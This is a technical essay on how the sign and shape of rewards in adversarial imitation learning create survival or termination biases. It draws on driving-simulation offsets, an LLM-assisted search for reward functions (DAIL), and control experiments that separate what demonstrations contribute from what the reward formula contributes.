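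Applied work, such as *MIMIC-MJX* and the drone planner by Kim and colleagues, still relies on ending episodes early. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* offers a compromise for agents that must respect safety limits. When an agent breaks a limit, the simulation continues but all later rewards are multiplied by exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the severity. At λc = 0.7, later rewards count for about half as much. This keeps the data from after the failure, but it makes the sign of the reward matter again. If a discriminator supplied negative rewards, the agent could reduce its future penalties by breaking the limits on purpose.

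## Keeping the bias and choosing it on purpose

A learned end reward, a signed reward and fixed-length episodes are all meant to stop the reward formula from favouring long or short episodes. A designer who knows which length suits the task can instead choose a formula that favours it. For example, the designer might favour long episodes in a traffic simulation, where cars should not crash, and short ones when training a robot arm to fetch a block quickly.

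A deliberate bias can make up for a limit of the discriminator, which can penalise the step on which a car crashes but, without a learned end reward, nothing after it. If every step earns a bonus, a car that crashes loses the bonuses for the rest of the drive, and the designer only has to supply one number. The bonus also helps early in training, when agents given the signed reward tend to learn to end the episode. Jena and colleagues warn that survival bias and termination bias may both hinder learning, but this matters less if the bias fits the task.

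### A survival bonus for simulated drivers

In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) predict how the traffic around an automated car will react to its plans. They simulate every surrounding vehicle with a copy of one policy, trained on drone recordings of real traffic using PPO and AIRL's signed reward. The simulation removes vehicles that collide or leave the road.

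With the plain signed reward, they got "suicidal vehicles leaving the track immediately". They therefore added c = 5 to the reward for every step, which they say promotes survival "without changing the optimal behavior with respect to the discriminator model". After ten simulated seconds, 0.65% of the vehicles had collided, compared with 10.61% with behavioural cloning. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the offset, because behavioural cloning has no reward to add it to.

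The group returned to the offset in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, December 2025). The effect of a fixed c depends on how strong the discriminator is. A weak discriminator can't reliably identify the agent's steps, so D stays near 0.5 and the signed reward is only slightly negative. A stronger one identifies them more reliably, which lowers D and the average reward. The same c then leaves less reward per step, so a vehicle forfeits less by crashing.

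The table shows the size of this effect when D is the same at every step. The episode lasts 50 steps and γ = 0.95, as in both papers. The last column is the discounted reward that a vehicle loses if it crashes on its first step.

| D on the agent's steps | Signed reward | With c = 5 | Reward lost by crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 4.59 | 80 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 2.06 | 36 |
| 0.005 | −5.29 | −0.29 | −5 |

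In the last row, the discriminator is so confident that crashing gives the higher return again, despite the offset. A researcher who compares two discriminator networks with the same c could therefore see more collisions from the agent trained with the better network.

Konstantinidis and colleagues replace the constant with an adaptive offset,

c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n),

where r_mean(n) is the average signed reward of the agent's steps in training round n, and r_target is the average that the designer wants. If the discriminator improves and r_mean falls from −1 to −3, the offset rises by 2 and the average reward stays at r_target. On average, a crash on the first step then costs 17.5 times r_target, however strong the discriminator is.

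### Whether the offset changes the best way to drive

An offset can change the policy's optimal behaviour when a vehicle can cut an episode short, although the later paper repeats the claim that it leaves this behaviour unaltered with respect to the discriminator. The claim is true for single steps, since adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which step looks more human.

Suppose a simulated driver can merge into a gap, with a 1% risk of a crash, or wait, with no risk. If it already merges exactly as often as people do, the signed reward is 0 for both choices, and neither is better. Once a positive offset is added to the reward at every step, merging carries a 1% risk of losing that offset on all later steps, so the driver does better to wait more often than people do.

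As it waits more, the discriminator starts to penalise waiting, and the two choices balance when the penalty equals the expected loss from a crash. If the driver's later steps look human, that loss is 0.87 with c = 5, 1.6 with a target of 9 and 5.8 with a target of 33. Because the signed reward is a logarithm, the driver's odds of waiting end up at about 2.4, 4.8 and 320 times the human odds. (This assumes that waiting has no other cost.)

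As with DAC, an offset would leave the optimal policy unchanged if the program added the missed bonuses to each crashed vehicle's return. But that would defeat the purpose of the offset, which keeps vehicles on the road by changing which policy is optimal.

Konstantinidis and colleagues tested the adaptive offset on GraphAIRL, their earlier driver model, with seven random seeds per version. They used two sets of drone recordings, INTERACTION (with a target of 33) and DeepScenario (with a target of 9). The position error is the distance between a simulated road user and its real counterpart after ten seconds. The collision rates exclude pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

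| Test | Collisions, c = 5 | Collisions, adaptive | Position error, c = 5 | Position error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | 1.09% | 0.67% | 7.86 m | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | 1.38% | 0.70% | 8.51 m | 9.05 m |
| Trained on DeepScenario, tested on INTERACTION | 5.54% | 3.24% | 16.05 m | 14.44 m |

Collisions fell in all three tests, but on INTERACTION the simulated traffic also deviated more from the real traffic. The group's combined score, which divides a position error by the share of vehicles that neither collide nor leave the road, worsened there from 12.49 to 12.94. At collision rates near 1%, this score mostly measures position error. Someone who needs a simulator without implausible crashes might still prefer the adaptive version.

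The experiment doesn't show that adaptation caused the improvement. The adaptive offset exceeds its target as long as the average signed reward is negative, so it was above 9 on one dataset and above 33 on the other, while the fixed offset was 5. A fixed offset of 12 or 36 might have prevented as many collisions. The argument about stronger discriminators is still sound, but testing it would require fixed and adaptive offsets of similar size.

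Konstantinidis and colleagues also varied the target from 1 to 39. Higher targets made the vehicles more robust, and at first they also reduced the position error, presumably because cars that leave the road end up far from those that stay on it. Beyond a certain point, the position error rose again. They conclude that the model "starts to prioritize robustness over realism", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the offset leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

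The scaling of advantages may be a second cause. Advantages are PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected, and their program rescales them to a standard spread. If a high target makes crashes account for most of that spread, smaller differences in the discriminator's scores have less influence on each update. The vehicles could then imitate people less closely even if the best policy had stayed the same.

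A designer can also penalize unwanted events directly, as *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) does by adding penalties to the imitation reward. Its simulated drivers came closer to human speeds, lane changes and time gaps than drivers trained without the penalties. Setting these penalties takes more work than setting one offset, but the designer's assumptions are easier to inspect, and a penalty for collisions doesn't affect harmless endings.

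### A reward formula written by a language model

Konstantinidis and colleagues chose their bias by hand, while Chirra and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used a search to find the whole reward assignment function. They started with the positive, negative, signed and FAIRL formulas. In each round, the program picked 20 pairs of functions and gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, the code and score of each pair. The model then wrote a new function meant to combine their strengths.

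The program trained agents with every new function and kept the ten best functions for the next round. Ten rounds produced 200 candidates in about three hours. All the agents played SpaceInvaders from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The score was the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, which measures how far the points in one collection would have to move to match the other. The prompt described adversarial imitation and the starting formulas but didn't mention how episodes end.

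The best function was

r(ℓ) = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1).

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(ℓ) is simply D. Since 0.5 · (tanh(ℓ) + 1) equals sigmoid(2ℓ), the formula can also be written as

r = D³ / (D² + (1−D)²).

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL, for Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning. On SpaceInvaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the return by 12.5% compared with GAIL's positive reward, the best of the starting formulas. The search selected the function on this same game, so results on other tasks matter more.

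They tested DAIL on two more MinAtar games, Asterix and Breakout, and on five robot tasks in the simulator Brax. On the games, DAIL did clearly better than all four starting formulas. On the robot tasks, it had the highest mean, but the signed reward had a slightly higher median and did better on Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target. DAIL also beat GAIL on SpaceInvaders with A2C, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that the search had not used.

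DAIL's lead over GAIL depends on the discriminator's training. Across the three games, DAIL did better with three of five regularisation settings, which restrict the discriminator in different ways, and GAIL with the other two. Without regularisation, GAIL scored 0.85 and DAIL 0.80, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. A regulariser can change how widely ℓ varies, and a function that is steep only in a narrow range may be sensitive to that.

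### What the evolved function pays for

DAIL's reward lies between 0 and 1, so it still gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode. A perfect copy of the expert receives 0.25 per step. DAIL differs from GAIL in how much it rewards steps that don't resemble the expert's. The table gives each reward as a share of its own value at ℓ = 0.

| ℓ | D | GAIL's positive reward | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
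| −2 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.9% |
| −1 | 0.27 | 45% | 13% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 189% | 258% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 307% | 346% |

With γ = 0.99, an agent that survives for 100 steps at ℓ = −2 receives a total discounted reward of 8.0 from GAIL, about as much as for 12 undiscounted steps that match the expert. DAIL gives 0.14 for the same 100 steps, less than it gives for a single matching step. Under DAIL, survival therefore brings appreciable reward only while the agent behaves somewhat like the expert.

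Chirra and colleagues explain the success in similar terms. During training, most of the agent's steps had ℓ between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2, which they associate with random behaviour. DAIL's reward is nearly flat at zero below −1.8 and rises through the range where most steps lie, so near-random steps get almost no reward, while better steps still get more than mediocre ones. They also suspect that the upper limit of 1 stabilises training, as bounded rewards have done elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

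An experiment on SpaceInvaders supports the first part. It compared the formula with each of its two factors, sigmoid(ℓ) and 0.5 · (tanh(ℓ) + 1), used alone as the reward. At ℓ = −2, sigmoid(ℓ) falls to 24% of its value at ℓ = 0, the tanh factor to 3.6%, and their product to 0.9%. The product did best and sigmoid(ℓ) worst, so the functions that gave less reward for poor steps produced better results. The sign of the reward can't explain this ranking, because all three functions stay between 0 and 1.

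HalfCheetah also provides some evidence. Every episode there had the same length, so survival bias was impossible. DAIL agents settled on less random actions than GAIL agents, and came close to an agent trained on the task's true reward.

### Whether the games simply rewarded survival

The signed and negative rewards did badly on MinAtar, and Chirra and colleagues suggest that mostly negative rewards encouraged the agents to end their games early. In all three games, the episode ends when the player makes a mistake by being hit, touching an enemy or missing the ball. A positive reward of almost any shape gives the agent a reason to avoid these mistakes.

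In the robot tasks, by contrast, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the signed reward did slightly better than GAIL's. Chirra and colleagues had not fixed the length of the games because doing so "significantly degraded performance", but they don't explain why it did. The extra steps may have wasted training data, or the fixed length may have removed a survival incentive that had been helping the agents. The drop in performance weakens the case for fixing episode lengths, at least for anyone who mainly wants a high score.

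An appendix to their paper sharpens the contrast by testing rewards derived from three other divergences. Each of these rewards can be positive or negative. The table shows two of them on the same scale as before.

| Task | Can the agent end the episode? | DAIL | Squared Hellinger | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | yes | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Breakout | yes | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
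| Ant | no | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | no | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.59 |
| Reacher | no | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | no | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

On both games, neither alternative did better than random play, although the squared Hellinger reward worked well on every robot and the total-variation reward worked on three. The total-variation reward is also bounded. It is 0.5 for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the agent, and −0.5 for pairs that the agent visits more often. A bounded reward was therefore not enough to succeed on MinAtar, most likely because the agent had an incentive to end episodes early.

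The other functions the search found fit this reading. Chirra and colleagues list the five best from each of three runs, two on SpaceInvaders and one on Breakout. Thirteen of these 15 functions are never negative, and the other two fall no lower than about −0.03. The search's initial population included signed and negative formulas, and nobody told the language model that survival mattered. Selection on games that penalize early endings was apparently enough to produce a survival bonus.

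These results suggest that the sign and shape of the reward had different effects. A survival incentive probably explains much of DAIL's lead over the signed reward on the games, but it cannot by itself explain DAIL's lead over GAIL, whose reward is also positive.

One could check the first conclusion by adding a learned end reward to the signed reward on MinAtar. Chirra and colleagues mention absorbing states in their review of earlier work, but none of their experiments, including those in the appendices, uses one. In Orsini and colleagues' comparison, an absorbing state removed the positive reward's advantage. If the same happened on MinAtar, much of DAIL's advantage there would come from the missing end reward. A search on a game that rewards finishing quickly would be equally informative, since it might select a negative function.

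### What the designer has to know in advance

Kostrikov and colleagues objected in 2018 that choosing a suitable reward formula requires "some knowledge of the true environment reward", and that users should not have to craft a new formula for every task. Imitation learning is most useful when nobody can write down the reward, but knowing that crashes are bad requires much less knowledge than writing down the whole reward.

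DAIL's evolved reward function can favor the wrong behavior when the task changes. In the three-state problem, its reward against an agent that loops once is 0.25 for entering the second room, 0.53 for leaving and 0 for going back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 0.78 and the path with one loop 1.01, so looping has the higher return, as it did with GAIL.

DAIL's reward for leaving is capped at 1, while looping forever gives a return of 12.4. Further training of the discriminator therefore cannot remove the survival bias here, though in theory it could with GAIL's uncapped reward. The same cap may stabilise training on the games.

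Knowing the right sign isn't always enough either. The best targets for the driving simulation were 9 on one dataset and 33 on the other, although both contain roundabouts, merging lanes and intersections. Konstantinidis and colleagues found these values by training models with 20 different targets and comparing them with real traffic. This is feasible with tens of thousands of recorded trajectories, but it is much harder with a handful of demonstrations.

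One number also cannot distinguish good endings from bad ones. In the first driving paper by Konstantinidis and colleagues, the program removes vehicles both when they crash and when they finish their route. If the training code gives no further reward in either case, the bonus for staying on the road also rewards vehicles for arriving late.

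## How much of the result comes from the demonstrations

If a simulated car stays on the road because every step earns a bonus, it has not learned to do so from recordings of human drivers. This matters to a researcher who wants to know how much an algorithm can learn from an expert, but hardly to an engineer who needs a traffic simulator without crashes. The choice among the four responses to reward bias depends largely on which of these is the goal. The most direct way to measure what the demonstrations contribute is to train an agent without them.

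### Agents trained on a constant reward

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state-action pair. With the positive reward, the agent therefore received 0.693 per step whatever it did. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, which used the demonstrations.

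Hopper's scoring helps to explain how an agent trained with a constant reward got a third of the expert's score. The task gives one point for every step that the robot stays upright, adds its forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still until time ran out would score about 1,000. Kostrikov and colleagues don't describe how their agent moved, but the constant reward gave it no reason to do more than stay upright. If it only balanced, its score overstates how much of the expert's skill it learned.

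The comparison with behavioural cloning is also less striking than it sounds, because the cloned policy learned from recordings that kept only every twentieth step. Kostrikov and colleagues write that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when it learns from the full recordings.

Jena and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their five MiniGrid tasks. A constant bonus of −log 0.5 per step never led to success on any task, but a constant penalty of log 0.5 often did. The table compares the penalty's success rates with those of the negative reward from a discriminator trained with 1,000 demonstrations.

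| Task | Constant penalty, no demonstrations | Negative reward, trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| DistShift | 0.65 | 0.85 |

On Empty, the demonstrations added nothing to the final success rate. On RedBlueDoors, they account for all of the success, because an agent trained only to finish will go straight to the blue door and skip the red one. DoorKey lies in between. The agent can finish only by reaching the goal, so the constant penalty already favours the right outcome, but it must first find the key by chance, and the demonstrations probably helped it find the way.

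The paper gives two success rates for GoToDoor, 0.38 in the results table and 0.25 in the text. According to the text, the agent runs to the nearest door, which is the red one a quarter of the time. Over 60 test episodes, the two rates amount to 23 and 15 successes. Only three agents produced those episodes, so the higher rate may still be due to chance.

The rate of 0.65 on DistShift is harder to explain. If the lava is closer than the goal, a constant penalty should send the agent into the lava. Perhaps two of the three agents happened to settle on the goal and the third on the lava, which would give a rate near two thirds. Dsouza's agent without demonstrations learned nothing in a similar room, so the result may not be reliable.

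### Demonstrations, reward formula and termination rule

An agent's success can come from the demonstrations, the reward formula or the rule that ends episodes. The demonstrations make the reward differ from one step to another. The formula sets the level around which the reward varies, and so its usual sign. The termination rule determines what the agent must do to keep collecting that reward or to stop collecting it.

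A constant bonus makes Hopper stay upright only because a fall ends the episode, so this effect requires both the reward formula and the termination rule.

A success rate therefore cannot be divided into additive shares for the demonstrations, the reward formula and the termination rule. On DoorKey, the demonstrations raised the rate from 0.25 to 1.00 under the negative reward but left it at 0.00 under the positive reward. An experiment can measure how much the demonstrations add for one combination of formula and termination rule, but the amount may be quite different for another.

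Kostrikov and colleagues write that it is hard to attribute a policy's performance to the learned reward, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm can often solve the task as long as the reward is strictly positive. This criticism applies to much of the evidence for GAIL on walking robots.

### Constant rewards after each correction

A discriminator that gives the same output everywhere should lead to different results under the four responses. With a learned end reward or fixed-length episodes, a constant reward adds up to the same return for every policy. On Hopper, an agent trained with this reward should therefore score about as well as an untrained one, apart from random drift in its policy.

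Kostrikov and colleagues report results with the constant discriminator only for the uncorrected reward. Running it with DAC would be an easy test of the program. If the agent's episodes kept getting longer after the estimated value of the absorbing state had converged, the correction would not be working.

A constant D of 0.5 is a poor choice for the test with the signed reward, because the reward is then 0 at every step and the agent has no incentive to prolong or end the episode, even without a correction. During training, D is usually below 0.5 on the agent's steps. A constant D of 0.4 gives −0.405 per step, or a discounted total of about −40.5 over a long episode at γ = 0.99. A fairer control would hold D at the trained discriminator's average output on the agent's steps.

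An offset deliberately added to the reward has almost the same effect without the demonstrations. In the driving simulation by Konstantinidis and colleagues, with an offset of c = 5 and the discriminator's output D fixed at 0.5, a car that crashes on its first step loses 87 points of discounted reward. With D fixed at 0.4, it loses 80. The car would have nearly the same incentive to stay on the road without any recorded traffic, but it would have no reason to drive like a person.

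None of this measures how much information about termination still leaks into the reward after a correction. To measure it with DAC, one could train a discriminator whose only input is the absorbing-state indicator. If the agent did as well as it does with the full discriminator, the demonstrations would have contributed only information about termination.

### Controls that separate the sources

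A constant discriminator removes the demonstrations and leaves the rest in place. Other controls keep the demonstrations and change something else.

| Control | What changes | Expected result if the agent follows the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Constant discriminator | No information from the expert | Much worse performance |
| Reversed sign | Survival incentive becomes termination incentive, or the reverse | Similar performance |
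| Paired tasks | The expert has the opposite goal in the same environment | Success on both tasks |
| Fixed length | The sign no longer affects episode length | Similar performance |

Jena and colleagues tested the reversed sign with both trained and constant discriminators. On Empty, changing the negative reward to the positive one reduced the success rate from 1.00 to 0.03, although both agents had the same demonstrations. Yawei Wang's comparison of reward formulas on walking robots shows the same sensitivity in the other direction. Such a failure shows that the formula can override the demonstrations. But reversing the sign hinders the agent as well as removing help, so an agent with the helpful sign may still have learned a lot from the demonstrations.

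Paired tasks avoid this problem because they don't change the algorithm. *DERAIL* provides such a pair, and all three versions of GAIL that it tested passed one task and failed the other. The two scores should be kept separate because *DERAIL* cuts off negative scores at −1, so an algorithm with a perfect score on one task and the lowest possible score on the other would average 0, the same as random behaviour.

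The pair has only three states, so a version for robots would be more informative. One could train a second Hopper expert to lie down as fast as possible, under the same termination rule. A method that learned from the demonstrations would hop when given the first expert's demonstrations and lie down when given the second's.

The benchmarks in *imitation* (2022), the paper that presents the library, already include fixed-length versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker, in which a fall doesn't end the episode. A control would also require running the same method on versions that do end at a fall, with everything else unchanged. Comparing the benchmark results with published scores on the standard tasks wouldn't isolate the effect of episode length, because the benchmark versions also add the robot's position to what the agent observes.

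In the miniature Atari games of Chirra and colleagues, fixing episode lengths made performance much worse. The agents may have relied on the termination rule, or they may simply have learned more slowly with fixed lengths. A second comparison is needed to help tell which, with another agent trained on the game's true reward under both fixed and variable lengths. If that agent's performance dropped just as far, slower learning would be enough to explain the result.

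### Reading a learned reward as the expert's goal

Some researchers want the reward itself, not just a policy. When they take a reward learned with AIRL and reuse it in a changed environment, for example, they assume it describes what the expert was trying to do, but part of that description may be arbitrary.

If all the expert's episodes last H steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step favours no policy. The expert's behaviour then fits the reward equally well with or without c, so no number of demonstrations can show which version is right.

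The difference appears when somebody reuses the reward in a task where episodes can end. For example, one learned reward for a hopping robot might give −0.1 per step of hopping and −0.6 per step on the ground, while another gives 0.9 and 0.4. The table shows the returns under each reward at γ = 0.99 for 1,000 steps of hopping and for lying on the ground from the first step.

| Reward | Hopping | On the ground, fixed length | On the ground, fall ends the episode |
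|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and −0.6 | −10 | −60 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 90 | 40 | 0.4 |

When episodes have a fixed length, hopping scores 50 points more than falling under both rewards. If a fall ends the episode, falling scores higher under the negative pair. Reading this reward as the expert's goal would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the expert was trying to fall.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* states the condition under which such differences are harmless. The paper concerns how to choose a good reward before adversarial training starts. It notes that nobody can recover the true reward from the expert's policy, even with complete knowledge of that policy and the environment, and that a shaped version is good enough:

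r̃ₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) − Φₕ(s) + E[Φₕ₊₁(s′)], with Φ = 0 after step H.

Here h is the step number, Φₕ is the potential of a state at that step, and E is the average over possible next states. As with the shaping bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, the potentials cancel over an episode, so the differences in expected return between policies don't change.

Adding a constant offset c to every step's reward is a special case, with Φₕ = −c · (H+1−h), which is −c times the number of steps left. But if a fall ends the episode after T steps, the potential at that point is −c · (H−T), not zero, so the condition no longer holds and the offset favours some policies over others.

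The reward the paper recommends has this problem. It starts from the log-probability that a cloned policy gives to each action. This log-probability is a shaped version of the true reward if the expert's probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with how good the action is. AIRL leads to the same quantity, because its discriminator outputs 0.5 only where exp(f) equals the policy's action probability, π(a|s), so f = log π(a|s).

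Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a cloned policy gives to the robot's action. With a discrete set of actions, this reward is never above zero. If the cloned policy gives the expert's usual action a probability of 0.9 and an action that makes the robot fall a probability of 0.001, hopping for 1,000 steps has an undiscounted return of −105. Falling at once has a return of −6.9 if the episode ends there, so the reward favors falling. If the episode continues and the cloned policy gives four actions equal probability while the robot is on the ground, the remaining 999 steps lower the return from falling to about −1,392, and the same reward favors hopping.

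In theory, the expert's true probability of falling could be low enough to prevent this, but a cloned policy can't estimate a probability that small from a few recordings. The issue doesn't arise in the paper's experiments, which use eight DMControl tasks where a fall doesn't end the episode. The method learned at least as fast there as the earlier adversarial methods.

With continuous actions, even the sign of the reward can depend on the choice of units. The policy then has a probability density, which can exceed 1. If a programmer measures the forces at three joints in units ten times as large, the density rises by a factor of 1,000 and its logarithm by 6.9 at every step, even though the expert hasn't changed. If episodes have a fixed length, this shift doesn't change which policy is best, but if a fall ends the episode, it could determine whether the robot tries to stay up.

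Recordings of episodes that can end early contain some evidence about the offset. An expert that keeps hopping when it could have fallen shows that it valued the steps ahead more than an immediate end, on the usual assumption that nothing after the end has any value. Following the advice to fix episode lengths gives a cleaner test of imitation, but it also removes the choices from which one could have learned the offset.

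Demonstrations can also leave parts of a goal other than the offset unspecified. In another of *DERAIL*'s tasks, the expert starts at the root of a small decision tree and always turns the same way, to the branch with the highest reward. The agent starts on a different branch, where that turn leads to a penalty. Algorithms that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random because they had learned to favour the turn. This failure would happen at any episode length and with any offset.

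### The same problem outside imitation

A similar bias arises in curiosity-driven learning, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that a network cannot yet predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used the squared prediction error as the reward. This is never negative, so the agent has a reason to stay alive whether or not it is curious. They point out that a reward of 1 per step alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout.

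The researchers hid the end of each episode from the agents, so death was just another transition, to be avoided only if what followed was boring. The agents still avoided dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. With one way of processing the images, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and the end-of-episode signal could not have been the reason.

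*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests agents that learn under safety limits, in a setup closer to the constant discriminator. A simulated muscle-driven body receives 1 minus a penalty for effort at each step. When the experimenters removed the penalty and trained for survival alone, estimated survival barely changed, from 0.691 to 0.683, and the task reward fell only from 0.822 to 0.794. The constant 1 provided nearly all the incentive to survive. Without the penalty, the agent used its muscles more, which the survival estimate doesn't measure.

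Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of reward-labeled recordings, has a related problem with a different cause. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on wrong rewards that were all zero, random between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On several Hopper datasets, some algorithms still learned good policies from the wrong rewards, and a few of these policies were better than those learned from the true reward.

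The cause is pessimism. It can't be a survival bonus, since a reward of zero contains none. Offline algorithms assign low values to situations missing from the data, because they cannot try them out. Recordings of bad behaviour end when the robot falls, so an agent can stay within the data for a long time only by following the recordings in which the robot stays up. In HalfCheetah, where all recordings have the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policies that produced the data.

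Li and colleagues turned the wrong rewards into a standard control. Their measure of how much the data favour good behaviour is

J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest true return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and the worst of these agents still gets 75, the measure is 4. It becomes infinite if even the worst agent matches the best achievable return, as happened with the expert recordings for Hopper and Walker2d. A benchmark with a high value can't show whether an algorithm makes good use of rewards.

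In adversarial imitation, a researcher may credit the demonstrations for results that come from the reward formula. The opposite mistake can happen in offline reinforcement learning, where a researcher may credit the reward for results that come from the recorded data. In both fields, researchers can detect the mistake by training with the supposed source of information removed or corrupted.

### When a prior becomes a confound

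One can reply that every learner needs prior assumptions, because a few hundred recorded steps don't determine what to do in situations the expert never met. *DERAIL* suggests that methods which learn a reward generalise better than behavioural cloning on some tasks because they are biased towards goal-directed behaviour. That bias isn't usually considered cheating, and a preference for survival is a much simpler assumption.

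This is a good reply to someone who objects to survival bonuses in general. But a bonus becomes a confound when its effects are credited to the demonstrations, for example when a high score on Hopper is cited as evidence that an algorithm can learn from four demonstrations. One test of such a claim is whether the agent would have behaved the same way if the expert had pursued the opposite goal.

A survival bonus confounds a comparison between two methods when only one of them has it. This can produce what the imitation library's developers call "illusory discrepancies" between algorithms. Giving both methods the same bonus makes the comparison fairer, but both may then score well without learning much from the expert.

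Testing on more tasks helps expose a survival bias only if longer episodes are better in some tasks and worse in others. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid all reward an agent for staying up, so a survival bonus helps on each of them, and averaging the four scores does not reduce its effect. Adding one task in which the expert finishes early would expose the bias better than adding ten more walking tasks.
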